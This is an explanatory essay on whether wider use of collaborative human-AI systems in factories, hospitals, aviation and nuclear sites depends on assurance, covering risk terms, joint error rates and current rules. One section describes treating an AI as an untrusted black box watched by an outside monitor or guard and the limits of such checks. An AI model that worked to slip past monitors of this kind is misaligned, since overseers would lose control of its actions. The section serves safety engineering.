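# Whether wider use of AI in critical domains depends on assuring the systems in which people and AI work together

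## What are collaborative AI, assurance and scale?

Collaborative AI is artificial intelligence that works with a person on a task, so that the result depends on both. Some factories have robots that handle parts next to a worker, and some hospitals have software that reads scans alongside a doctor. Many engineers and regulators, and some users, hold that such systems will spread in critical domains only if there is good evidence that the person and the AI are safe together. The best-known version of this claim comes from robotics. In *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) argue that these systems have had little impact so far because work remains to be done on managing their risks. Most of the words in the claim have technical meanings that differ from their everyday ones.

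### Critical domains and collaborative AI systems

A critical domain is a field of work in which a failure can kill or injure people or cut off an essential service. Aviation, medicine, power supply and factory work with heavy machinery are critical domains. Film recommendation is not, however many people rely on it, because a bad recommendation does little harm. Some work within a critical domain also carries little risk. For example, software that assigns parking spaces at a hospital is very unlikely to hurt anyone.

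In a collaborative AI system, a person and an AI component work on the same task, and the result depends on both. Adigun and colleagues describe an example at Fraunhofer Italia, a research institute in Bolzano, where a robot arm and a worker sort objects on a conveyor belt. The arm's software classifies the objects by shape and colour. It is a machine learning component, which means it derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and it keeps learning from the worker's gestures while the belt runs. If it learns badly, the arm may move in a way the worker does not expect and hit them.

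Another example is software that reads chest scans with a radiologist. It marks spots that could be tumours, and the radiologist looks at the scan and the marks before writing the report. The software has no moving parts that could injure someone, but if it leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist also misses it, the patient goes home untreated.

Roboticists use "collaborative" in a narrow sense that requires a shared physical space, and only the robot arm meets it. Part 1 of *Robotics*, the 2025 safety standard for industrial robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a collaborative task as the part of a robot's sequence during which the robot application and an operator are inside the same safeguarded space. This definition doesn't require a common goal or AI, so an arm that repeats one fixed program can qualify. For Adigun and colleagues, a collaborative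 AI system must share a space with people, pursue a goal with them and contain machine learning.

The 2025 standard also drops the term "collaborative robot". An arm is not collaborative in itself, because the danger depends on what it carries, how fast it moves and who stands near it. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 2 of the standard, covers complete installations and contrasts an arm that handles a hot metal bolt with one that handles a box of paper tissues. In ISO's view, only the whole application can be validated as collaborative. An engineer at a robotics company made the same point to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive, calling collaboration "a feature of how the robot is utilized".

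The broad sense requires a shared task but not a shared space. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, describe a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that work interdependently towards a shared goal. They reviewed 54 experiments on such teams. The AI had an advisory role in 32 of them and managed others in only 2. In a common arrangement, the AI recommended something and the person accepted or rejected it, which is roughly how the radiologist works.

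Hughes and Habli are not happy with the definition, though, because it covers both a guard who uses face recognition to check faces at a door and two people who fly a reconnaissance mission with an AI. They sorted the experiments into five main types of team and doubt that findings about one type apply to another. Gaming, which is very different from surgery, was also the most common field of application in their sample. Still, a claim about hospitals and aircraft as well as factories needs the broad sense, because the narrow one is about robots.

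On either meaning, the person is part of the system. Engineers ordinarily use the word this way. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a joint vocabulary from three standards bodies, lists humans among the elements that can make up a system, and counts the personnel needed to run a system as part of a complete one. So a figure for how many tumours the scan software finds by itself describes only one component. The patient's safety depends on how many the software and the radiologist find together.

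### Hazard and risk

Machine designers mean different things by "hazard" and "risk". In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the basic standard for machine design, harm is physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. These terms are settled. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) quotes the same wording for hazard and harm from the existing standard.

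On the sorting line, the moving arm is the hazard, and the worker reaching across the belt creates a hazardous situation. The risk depends on how often the arm is likely to hit the worker's hand and how severe the injury would be. Both are needed to compare risks, because an arm that brushes a sleeve every week may carry less risk than one that breaks a wrist once in ten years.

For AI in general, it works better to define a hazard slightly more loosely, as any circumstance that can lead to harm. An unmarked tumour is then a hazard, just as a moving arm is.

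Machine learning makes the probability half of risk harder to estimate, because that probability can change with the surroundings. Adigun and colleagues give the example of light level, which affects how well a vision component detects a person, and so whether the arm brakes in time. Changing the lamps can therefore raise the risk even if the arm and its software stay the same.

No design eliminates risk. ISO calls the risk that remains after all protective measures "residual risk", and it calls a risk tolerable when people accept it in a given context, "based on the current values of society". A system is called safe enough when its residual risk is tolerable. Engineers can estimate residual risk, but deciding whether it is tolerable is partly a social judgement, which may well differ for a factory worker and for a patient.

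### Assurance, and what it is not

Assurance is the work of producing and judging evidence that a system is safe enough, or good enough, for a stated use. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary formally defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Assurance therefore always concerns a specific claim about a system rather than the system as a whole. For example, the claim might be that a robot arm doing a particular job on a particular line will not injure the person beside it. A proper claim states a property, the limits it must stay within, the conditions and period for which it holds, and how much uncertainty is allowed.

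Testing is one source of evidence for assurance. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes a test as a pass-or-fail check of a single function. For example, a tester might put a hand half a metre from the gripper to check that the arm stops. Even after a thousand passes, the result might not hold in the workplace if the workers wear gloves and the testers did not, so someone has to argue that the tests are relevant to the real job. Evidence can also come from inspections, simulations and audits, or from the way a team built the system, such as how it checked the labels on its training images. Dstl also recommends looking for unfavourable evidence, and warns that a team that finds none probably has not looked hard enough.

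Certification is a formal statement, usually from an independent body, that a product or organisation meets a fixed set of requirements. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides assurance into measuring, evaluating and communicating, and treats certification as one way to communicate the result to outsiders. Conformity assessment, a closely related term, is the legal procedure that shows a product meets the requirements for sale or use. A certificate covers only the listed requirements, so a robot arm can meet every requirement for arms before anyone has examined it with the gripper, belt and worker it will operate alongside. A company may also have strong evidence for its system but no certificate. Assurance comes in degrees, whereas a product either has a certificate or doesn't, and Dstl notes that more assurance takes more evidence and costs more.

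Trust is an attitude. A worker may trust a robot arm merely because it has not hit anyone yet, or distrust a well-proven one because it is loud. The UK government's guide uses "justified trust" for trust that rests on evidence of trustworthiness. Assurance can supply that evidence, but it cannot make people act on it. Dstl points out that a system with excellent assurance can still fail.

### A small assurance case

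An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Real cases can run to many pages, but a simplified one for the sorting arm, with invented figures, fits in a few lines.

The claim is that during normal sorting, on any shift, the arm never touches the worker's hand while it is moving. The argument has two premises:

1. The vision software reports a hand whenever one comes within 60 centimetres of the arm.
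2. Once the software reports a hand, the arm stops before the two can meet, and it stays still until the hand has moved away again.

The claim follows if both premises are true, so each needs evidence. For the first, the engineers run 20,000 simulated reaches across the belt, and the software reports the hand in time in every one. For the second, they load the real arm with its heaviest part, run it at full speed and measure its stopping time and distance. Such measurements are routine. Part 1 of the robot standard has an annex on stopping time and distance, and Part 2 has one on the separation distance between person and machine.

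Then a reviewer asks about the night shift. All 20,000 simulated reaches assumed bright light of 1,000 lux, but the hall has only 200 lux at night. Safety engineers call this doubt a defeater, an objection that challenges the validity of a claim by exposing a gap in the evidence or the reasoning. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a paper on how to record such objections, lists a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim as one reason for raising them. That reason applies here because the claim covers every shift, including those darker than the simulations assumed.

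The reviewer has removed the reason for believing the first premise, and therefore the claim, even though the stopping measurements are as good as they were. This does not show that the arm is dangerous at night, because the software may work perfectly well at 200 lux. The engineers can repeat the simulations in dim light, fit a sensor that halts the arm when the light drops below 1,000 lux, or limit the claim to the day shift. Limiting the claim requires no engineering but makes it much less useful.

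Nobody had written down the assumption about the light. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes implicit assumptions as frequent in these documents and as a source of false confidence when reviewers overlook them. The word "never" is another weakness in the toy case, because no finite number of simulated reaches can establish it. A serious case would claim instead that contacts are rarer than some stated rate.

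### Scale

Scale is how many sites use a system routinely and how much of the work it takes part in. Pilots and demonstrations do not count, so the arm in Bolzano, which is a demonstration, does not add to scale however well it sorts.

Scale affects safety because total risk grows with the number of systems in use and the time they run. Dstl calls this risk exposure. Suppose a robot arm injures somebody once in a million operating hours. One arm that runs 2,000 hours a year will injure somebody about once in 500 years, but ten thousand such arms will injure about 20 people every year. Evidence that was enough for a pilot may not be enough at that scale, so Dstl wants a large amount of assurance for systems that are deployed in their thousands and run for years.

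There are three usual ways to measure scale. The number of units installed is the easiest to count because manufacturers know what they have sold, but an idle robot arm counts as much as one that runs three shifts. The number of sites in routine use excludes idle machines, but a hospital that runs scan-reading software on every patient counts the same as one that runs it on a single scanner one day a week. The share of cases handled, such as the percentage of a country's chest scans that the software helps to read, is closest to what people mean when they say a technology has spread, but it is the hardest figure to get because it requires records from users as well as sellers.

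The number of approved medical AI products shows how many may be sold, but people often cite it as evidence that use is spreading. An approved product adds one to the total whether it has no buyers or runs in a thousand hospitals. A running total of approvals also does not fall when hospitals stop using the software.

The count of approvals has a more serious defect when the question is whether wider use depends on assurance. Regulators generally grant approval based on safety evidence, so the count partly measures how much assurance work companies have completed. Anyone who treats it as a measure of use will find that use rises with assurance, even if no one uses the approved products.

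## Why is wider use said to depend on assuring people and AI together?

Adigun and colleagues published the final version of their article in March 2022 in *Computer*, a magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Their claim about slow uptake is causal, and it breaks down into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Few sites use collaborative AI routinely.
2. The main reason is that nobody has managed its risks well enough yet.
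3. Better assurance would bring those risks under control, or show that they are already tolerable.
4. So better assurance would lead to wider use.

Deployment figures would show whether few sites use collaborative AI, but Adigun and colleagues give none. Their paper is a research agenda, which identifies open problems and sets out a vision for solving them, and they treat low uptake as background. The link between low uptake and risk is harder to establish. A factory may do without a robot arm for other reasons, for example because the arm costs too much or sorts more slowly than the people it would work beside. Better assurance could also reduce use, because if engineers examine an arm and find that it can break workers' wrists, the factory should switch it off.

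The argument is stronger if it claims only that better assurance is necessary for wider use. Without it, use may well stay small, even if price and performance are also obstacles. To argue that better assurance would be enough to widen use, one would have to show that the other obstacles are minor.

Others made similar claims at the time. In the same issue of *Computer*, Freeman, Batarseh and colleagues (2022) wrote that "widescale adoption" of intelligent algorithms requires engineers to provide assurances that an algorithm will perform as intended. Three months earlier, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had given an economic reason in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). It wrote that assurance plays an "important enabling role" in the development and deployment of AI because buyers lack information. For example, a hospital usually can't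 check a seller's accuracy figures for scan-reading software. If it doesn't trust them, it may turn down a good product for fear that the software won't work or that a failure will damage its reputation. An independent assessor can check the evidence and explain it in terms the hospital can use.

All of these people work on assurance, so their agreement is weak evidence about what buyers do. CDEI also warns that without good assurance, some organisations may trust and deploy systems that don't deserve trust, while others reject good ones. A shortage of assurance could therefore raise or lower total use.

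### Legal, commercial and moral dependence

"Depends on" can mean at least three things. The dependence is legal if a regulator refuses permission without evidence, and commercial if buyers or insurers hold back without it. It is moral if wide use without evidence would be wrong because it would expose people to risks that nobody has shown to be tolerable.

Suppose a factory owner buys 500 sorting arms after reading only a brochure, no law prevents the purchase, and an insurer covers the arms without asking questions. Use has spread without assurance, so this case counts against both the legal and the commercial claim. It doesn't count against the moral claim, because the purchase doesn't show that the owner should have bought the arms.

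Legal and commercial dependence predict slow uptake, but moral dependence doesn't. If the law slows uptake, use should be low where regulators demand evidence first, as they do for aircraft, and should rise soon after approval. If buyers slow it, use should stay low even after approval, or where no approval is necessary, until buyers see evidence that convinces them. Adigun and colleagues are trying to explain why uptake has been slow, so they need either the legal or the commercial reading.

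Commercial pressure probably restrains adoption least where the moral claim matters most. The owner who buys a robot arm saves money, while the worker beside it takes most of the physical risk. The owner therefore has little commercial reason to wait for evidence unless injuries are expensive for the business.

### Why the pair needs assurance

Everything so far would apply equally to an AI that works alone. The reason to assure the person and the AI together comes from probability. A joint failure is a case in which the AI errs and the person does not correct the error, and its probability is:

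P(joint failure) = P(AI errs) × P(person misses the error, given that the AI erred)

Suppose a million scans show tumours that need treatment. The software misses 5% of them (50,000), and a radiologist working alone misses 10% (100,000). If their errors are independent, the radiologist also misses 10% of the tumours the software missed, so together they miss 5,000. But if the radiologist catches only 40% of the software's misses, together they miss 30,000. Testing the software and the radiologist separately would give the same results in both cases.

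Even with 30,000 misses, the pair does better than either the software or the radiologist alone, provided the radiologist acts on every tumour the software marks. But an engineer who multiplied the two test results in the assurance case would promise 5,000 missed tumours, and the real number would be six times as high. To reach 5,000 by improving only the software, its developers would have to cut its miss rate from 5% to about 0.8%.

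Errors can coincide because some cases are hard for both the software and the person. Both the software and the radiologist may miss a faint tumour behind a rib, even if neither influences the other. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models this for software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. In the model, the probability that both miss a feature is the product of the two miss rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the person. If hard cases alone explained the 30,000 misses in the example, the covariance would be 0.03 − 0.005 = 0.025.

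Hard cases can have a large effect. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) covers three datasets of human judgements, including 10,000 images labelled by 2,571 people. It found that three people who labelled the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The factor was 2.7 both for people judging emotions in clips and for people forecasting events. The datasets cover groups of people, not a person working with an AI, so the numbers don't apply to radiology, but they are a good reason not to assume that errors are independent.

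Errors can also coincide because the AI influences the person. A radiologist may look less carefully at a scan that the software has left unmarked. In theory, the radiologist could read the scan first and consult the software afterwards, but Strigini and colleagues doubt that readers reliably stick to this procedure. They therefore give a more general formula, which doesn't assume that the person works independently:

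P(person fails) = P(person fails, given that the AI is right) × P(AI is right) + P(person fails, given that the AI errs) × P(AI errs)

The second part of the sum is the joint failure. The first part covers cases that the AI gets right but the person gets wrong, such as when the radiologist dismisses a correct mark. If the radiologist dismissed just over 2% of the 950,000 correct marks in the example, the pair would miss another 20,000 tumours and do no better than the software alone.

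The 40% catch rate is invented, but it isn't especially pessimistic. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), panels of three people were right on 36.7% of the items an AI got wrong, and on 20.6% when they had the AI's suggestions. The comparison was observational, and the tasks were not medical.

A more accurate AI can make the pair less accurate. Suppose a new version of the software misses only 4% of tumours, but the radiologist comes to rely on it and catches only 20% of its misses. The pair now misses 32,000 tumours instead of 30,000. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives the same kind of effect in a mathematical model of human-AI teams. In that model, a team whose human member weighs all the evidence perfectly is never less accurate than the human or the AI alone. The effect arises when people put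 the wrong amount of trust in the AI or overlook how much its evidence overlaps with their own.

The reverse is possible too. Software that misses 10% of tumours looks twice as bad as the original, but if its misses are mostly obvious ones and the radiologist catches 97% of them, the pair misses only 3,000. Anyone who chose between the two programs by their solo test results would therefore pick the wrong one. Strigini and colleagues hoped their models would help identify cases where a designer should accept a less effective machine because its errors differ more from the user's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI assistants that look for hazards: a modestly accurate assistant can be well worth having if it tends to overlook different hazards from the person.

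### Safe AI or safe use of AI?

People who agree that the whole system matters still disagree about where most of the effort should go. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, observe that as AI takes over more of a system, attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They think this shift is a mistake. Engineers can assure ordinary software because they know exactly how it works, but they don't know that about a trained model. Further training can suppress many of a language model's bad outputs, but it leaves a huge number of individually rare defects. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it intractable to align opaque models, that is, to give them the right aims and behaviour. They would treat the AI as an untrusted black box, have something outside it check what it does, and direct regulation at the deployed system and its context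 of use.

Their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), gives the simple example of an AI flying a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone strays. The engineers need strong evidence about the navigation and guidance systems, but they don't need to explain the AI.

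Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, connect this to uptake. If the AI itself must be demonstrably safe, engineers have to choose simpler techniques or restrict what the model can learn, and they lose much of the benefit of using AI. With a separate safety layer, they can use more capable models. If that is right, wider use depends much more on assuring systems, which engineers have done for decades, than on assuring neural networks.

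Winther and Fredriksen leave human-AI interaction out of their paper, and that is the difficult part of a collaborative system. The drone's navigation system checks its position the same way on every flight, but a radiologist who has seen the software get a thousand scans right may check the next one differently. Bloomfield and Rushby write that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. They also see no feasible way to validate that two components fail independently, although engineers can justify modest confidence in that independence and can detect signs that it is absent.

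The best argument for concentrating on the AI is that many organisations may build on the same general-purpose model, such as a large language model behind a chatbot. If a hospital, a bank and a shipping company all use it, one defect can reach all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves suggest that such a model should perhaps have higher assurance than any single application, because it will face more demands. Checks outside the main AI also have limits. A guard on a self-driving car has to detect pedestrians, which generally takes machine learning, so the engineers still rely on some AI. Adding a second model may not help much, because two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*). A more reliable AI also helps if people's behaviour stays the same. With the radiologist's catch rate fixed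 at 40%, halving the number of cases the software misses also halves the number that the pair misses.

Bloomfield and Rushby have the better argument for a system with one known use, such as the sorting arm, because the hazards depend on where and how people use it. McDermid and colleagues note that the same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in a care home and in a factory. General-purpose models also need evidence of their own, and McDermid and colleagues sketch a safety case that includes it. Arguments about the model support an argument about the system in which people use it, and an ethical argument covers the trade-offs between risks and benefits for those affected. But evidence about the model can't replace evidence about the system, because testing the AI alone can't show how often a person will catch its errors.

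### Does assurance come after adoption?

One objection to the whole claim is that AI spreads first, and people pay for assurance only after something goes wrong. Some of the evidence comes from supporters of assurance. CDEI found that early demand came mainly from companies worried about their reputations, along with developers who wanted to build AI responsibly, and that public awareness was growing in response to "high profile failures". More recently, Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, reported in *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry* that it had found examples of weak risk management in AI systems that companies were already developing and using. It sent the industry a memorandum explaining that the existing rules on risk also apply to AI.

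A deeper version of the objection is that some evidence can only come from use. An aircraft type may fly for a billion hours over its lifetime, and nobody can test it for that long before it carries passengers.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a good reply to this, which they call bootstrapping. In the first year only a few machines are in service, and they may run for a total of 100,000 hours. If engineers have examined the design and are, say, 95% confident that it contains no faults, then 10,000 hours of testing without a failure can justify confidence in that first year. A safe first year then supports wider use in the second, and so on. Some assurance therefore comes before the first use, and more comes before each expansion.

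Bootstrapping depends heavily on initial confidence in the design. Without it, Bloomfield and Rushby note, a system that has run for a given number of hours without failure has only about even odds of running that long again without one. Bootstrapping also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is doubtful for a robot arm that keeps learning from the workers around it. Early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as ethically sound because the risk must be tolerable from the start, but early users may want a say in what counts as tolerable.

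Bootstrapping describes how careful developers can expand, but it doesn't stop careless ones from expanding faster. Some companies adopt AI before they have managed its risks, so legal and commercial pressure doesn't always hold use back. These companies may not be able to keep using it, however. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had knocked under its wheels, although Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor initial response probably contributed to the decision.

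## What must be shown before such a system may be used?

The law already requires evidence before some uses of AI in critical domains. A nuclear operator in Britain has to justify a change that affects safety before making it. In the United States, a company generally needs the medical regulator's permission to sell software that reads scans, but it may not need anyone's permission to sell software that suggests treatments to doctors. As of December 2026, most of the rules written specifically for AI do not apply yet, and few rules of any kind require measuring how well the person and the AI perform together.

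### Robots and machinery

The sorting arm falls under ISO 10218, the two-part robot standard. A standard is not a law, but authorities in the European Union (EU) presume that a product meets the legal requirements a standard covers if the product follows that standard and the European Commission has recognised it for this purpose.

The 2025 edition took nearly eight years to write, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It includes the rules for collaborative applications that were previously in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. But ISO (2025) still describes TS 15066 as a complement to the new standard on its page for Part 2, so the merger isn't evidence that ISO has withdrawn the older document.

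Most of the evidence concerns the machine's protective functions. The arm's manufacturer and the company that builds the arm into a working line (the integrator) assess the risks and show that functions such as stopping are reliable enough. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists two new classes of robot with their own reliability requirements, and a test for the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert.

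This evidence covers the risk that the arm will hit the worker and the risk that the worker will misuse the arm. ISO includes misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. Stopping tests don't measure whether the worker would notice that the software had misread a shape.

ANSI's list of the main changes includes cybersecurity but not machine learning, and ISO's description of what Part 2 covers doesn't mention machine learning either. The standard still applies to learned software, because a vision component that triggers the stop has to be reliable enough to do so. But the usual ways of showing reliability suit software that engineers wrote to a specification. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes this gap in existing development standards. The problems include the difficulty of tracing what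 a model does back to a requirement and a lack of methods for verifying datasets.

Part 2 also leaves out medical uses, nuclear environments and places open to the public, so anyone who installs a robot there needs other evidence.

EU law requires outside assessment in some cases. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but if a safety component has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the manufacturer must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

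Suppose the arm in Bolzano goes on sale. The rule applies if the arm's learned software decides when to stop it. The rule doesn't apply if the software only decides which bin an object belongs in and a conventional light curtain stops the arm when a hand comes near, because the learned part then has no safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason to keep AI out of the safety function, which Bloomfield and Rushby recommend on engineering grounds. The rule's wording is harder to apply to software that learned from examples but stopped learning before the sale.

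In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from direct application of the detailed requirements in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until they do, notified bodies may be assessing learned safety components without such requirements for up to a year and a half.

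### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its demands on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because the Act lists their use, as it does for safety components in electricity supply, and others because they are part of a product that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep records and make it accurate and secure.

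Article 14 deals with the person. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information shows that it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
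- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This evidence concerns the person's opportunities more than their performance. In the scan example, the provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about over-reliance and a button for dismissing marks whether the radiologist caught 40% of the software's misses or 80%. An assessor might read "effectively" as requiring evidence of the catch rate, but Article 14 sets no figure. It also leaves open whether people can carry out the oversight it describes, which is a question for psychology.

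Under the Act, the provider often assesses its own system. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition can require assessment by an outside body. The Act therefore does not require independent assessment of AI for the electricity grid. For a medical device, the notified body that already examines the product also checks that it meets the AI requirements.

None of these requirements binds anyone yet. The European Union's 2026 amendments left Article 14 unchanged but postponed it and the other high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, instead of 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said this was because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

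The means of assurance were late, so the EU postponed the duty to provide it. Companies could keep selling their systems under whatever product law already covered them, which fits poorly with the idea that systems are not used until they are assured.

Some older systems are also exempt. A company that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A private clinic could therefore buy a new copy of scan-reading software in 2031 that nobody has ever assessed against Article 14, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption may not last long in practice, because AI companies often revise their models, but it gives them some reason to delay improvements that would count as significant changes.

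### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by its relationship to the person who uses it. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
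| 2 | Cooperates or collaborates with a person, and takes decisions or actions under that person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

If hospitals used this scheme, scan-reading software would be at Level 1 and the sorting arm at about Level 2, where EASA places human-AI teaming.

EASA suggests that authorities ask an applicant what the system is for, what its limits are, how the developer chose the data, and whether the tests cover abnormal and rare conditions as well as normal ones. The applicant should also explain how it will detect declining performance after the system enters service. EASA goes further than Article 14 on the human role. It writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

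Stroeve and colleagues also want people and AI assessed together. Their example is software that helps air traffic controllers put aircraft in order. Measuring the accuracy of the suggested order would not show what happens when a controller rejects a suggestion during a busy hour.

EASA's rules for AI are still proposals. In November 2025, the agency published a first set of detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, for comment. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds Level 3, for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In September, the agency was still working to apply the framework to individual domains, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

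Ordinary certification still applies to aircraft, even though the rules for AI aren't final. In July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues wrote that no AI system with a medium level of automation was in use in aviation operations, and that AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms was still in research and development. We would expect this if wider use legally depended on assurance, but also if the technology weren't ready, so low use in aviation can't by itself show whether it does.

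### Medical software in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require permission before medical software is sold if the software counts as a device. For many devices, the manufacturer has to show that the product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Riskier products need more direct evidence. The evidence can include studies of doctors using the software, but how much it shows about that use depends on the product.

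Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016. The current interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. This guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is. Software escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
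2. It works with medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and is not meant to replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads chest scans fails the first condition, even if its role is small. A program that summarises the radiologist's written findings may pass. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is a device, because the third condition requires recommendations to go to a health professional.

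Urgency also affects whether FDA regulates software. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The reason is automation bias, which FDA says gets worse in urgent situations because the doctor has too little time to consider other information. Sepsis alerts count as devices for the same reason.

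The heart example also shows how FDA has recently loosened its enforcement. Software that gives only one recommendation doesn't meet the third condition, so it is still legally a device. But FDA now says it won't enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review (2026) reports that FDA made its January changes without seeking public comment.

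The fourth condition depends heavily on what the developer discloses. One of FDA's examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. FDA still treats it as a device because the doctor can't see which inputs it uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or what most influenced a recommendation. By implication, a developer who disclosed all this could avoid FDA review.

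A doctor can use the disclosed basis for a recommendation to catch an error, but a busy doctor may not read it. The exemption assumes that doctors will miss few enough errors when this information is available. FDA says developers may need usability tests in some cases to check that their approach works. But it doesn't require every developer to measure how often doctors accept bad recommendations, so that rate is unknown for some products that reach hospitals.

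### Nuclear sites in Britain

Under existing law, the company that holds the licence for a British nuclear site must produce a safety case, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses. The evidence in it covers operators as well as equipment. Britain has no separate licensing system for AI on these sites. ONR's policy paper on AI (2024) explains how this approach fits the government's five general principles, which include safety, transparency and accountability.

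In principle, a licensee can therefore use AI now, but it is much harder to know what evidence would be enough. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* describes an early trial of a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone seeks permission for it. The regulators concluded that there was little established good practice against which to judge AI. British safety regulators rely on such practice when they decide whether a company has done enough, so the first applicant has to help work out the standard it must meet.

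ONR has continued with this approach, and in May it announced the results of a seven-month sandbox on computer vision and data classification (ONR, 2026). ONR warns that the resulting report, *Regulatory sandboxing*, is not a formal regulatory position.

ONR also commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which gives the safety consultancy's view, not the regulator's. Adelard recommends studying the whole system, including its operators, before analysing the hazards of the AI component. Operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can recognise when the AI is going wrong and work out why. A safety case that relied on operators to do this demanding job would need evidence about their training and the design of their screens.

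To assure AI that keeps learning in service, engineers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. An arm like the one in Bolzano would struggle to meet that standard unless something outside the learned software kept it safe. Adelard expects fewer difficulties with AI used in design and maintenance, where people may be able to verify its output before anything depends on it.

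### Can a developer avoid the rules by calling the product advice?

A company can often sell software without FDA review, provided the product is designed to qualify and not just labeled that way. The software must not analyze images or instrument signals or be meant for emergencies. It must also be intended for professionals and give them an explanation they can check.

The AI Act gives a developer less discretion. The European Union's amendments to the Act define a safety component partly by its intended purpose, which the provider determines. They exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

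Suppose a program advises electricity grid operators on which lines to switch off. The provider may call it user assistance, but a bad recommendation could cut power to a hospital. The provider might answer that an operator would catch the mistake. Whether the system is high-risk could then depend on how often operators catch such mistakes, which the provider is the first to judge. This argument wouldn't help the maker of an AI medical device that needs outside assessment, because the device itself is the regulated product.

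In aviation, EASA classes advice from AI as Level 1 and keeps it within its framework. EASA says an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This test is stricter than FDA's because it requires someone to actually check the output, while FDA's requires only that a doctor be able to check the basis for a recommendation.

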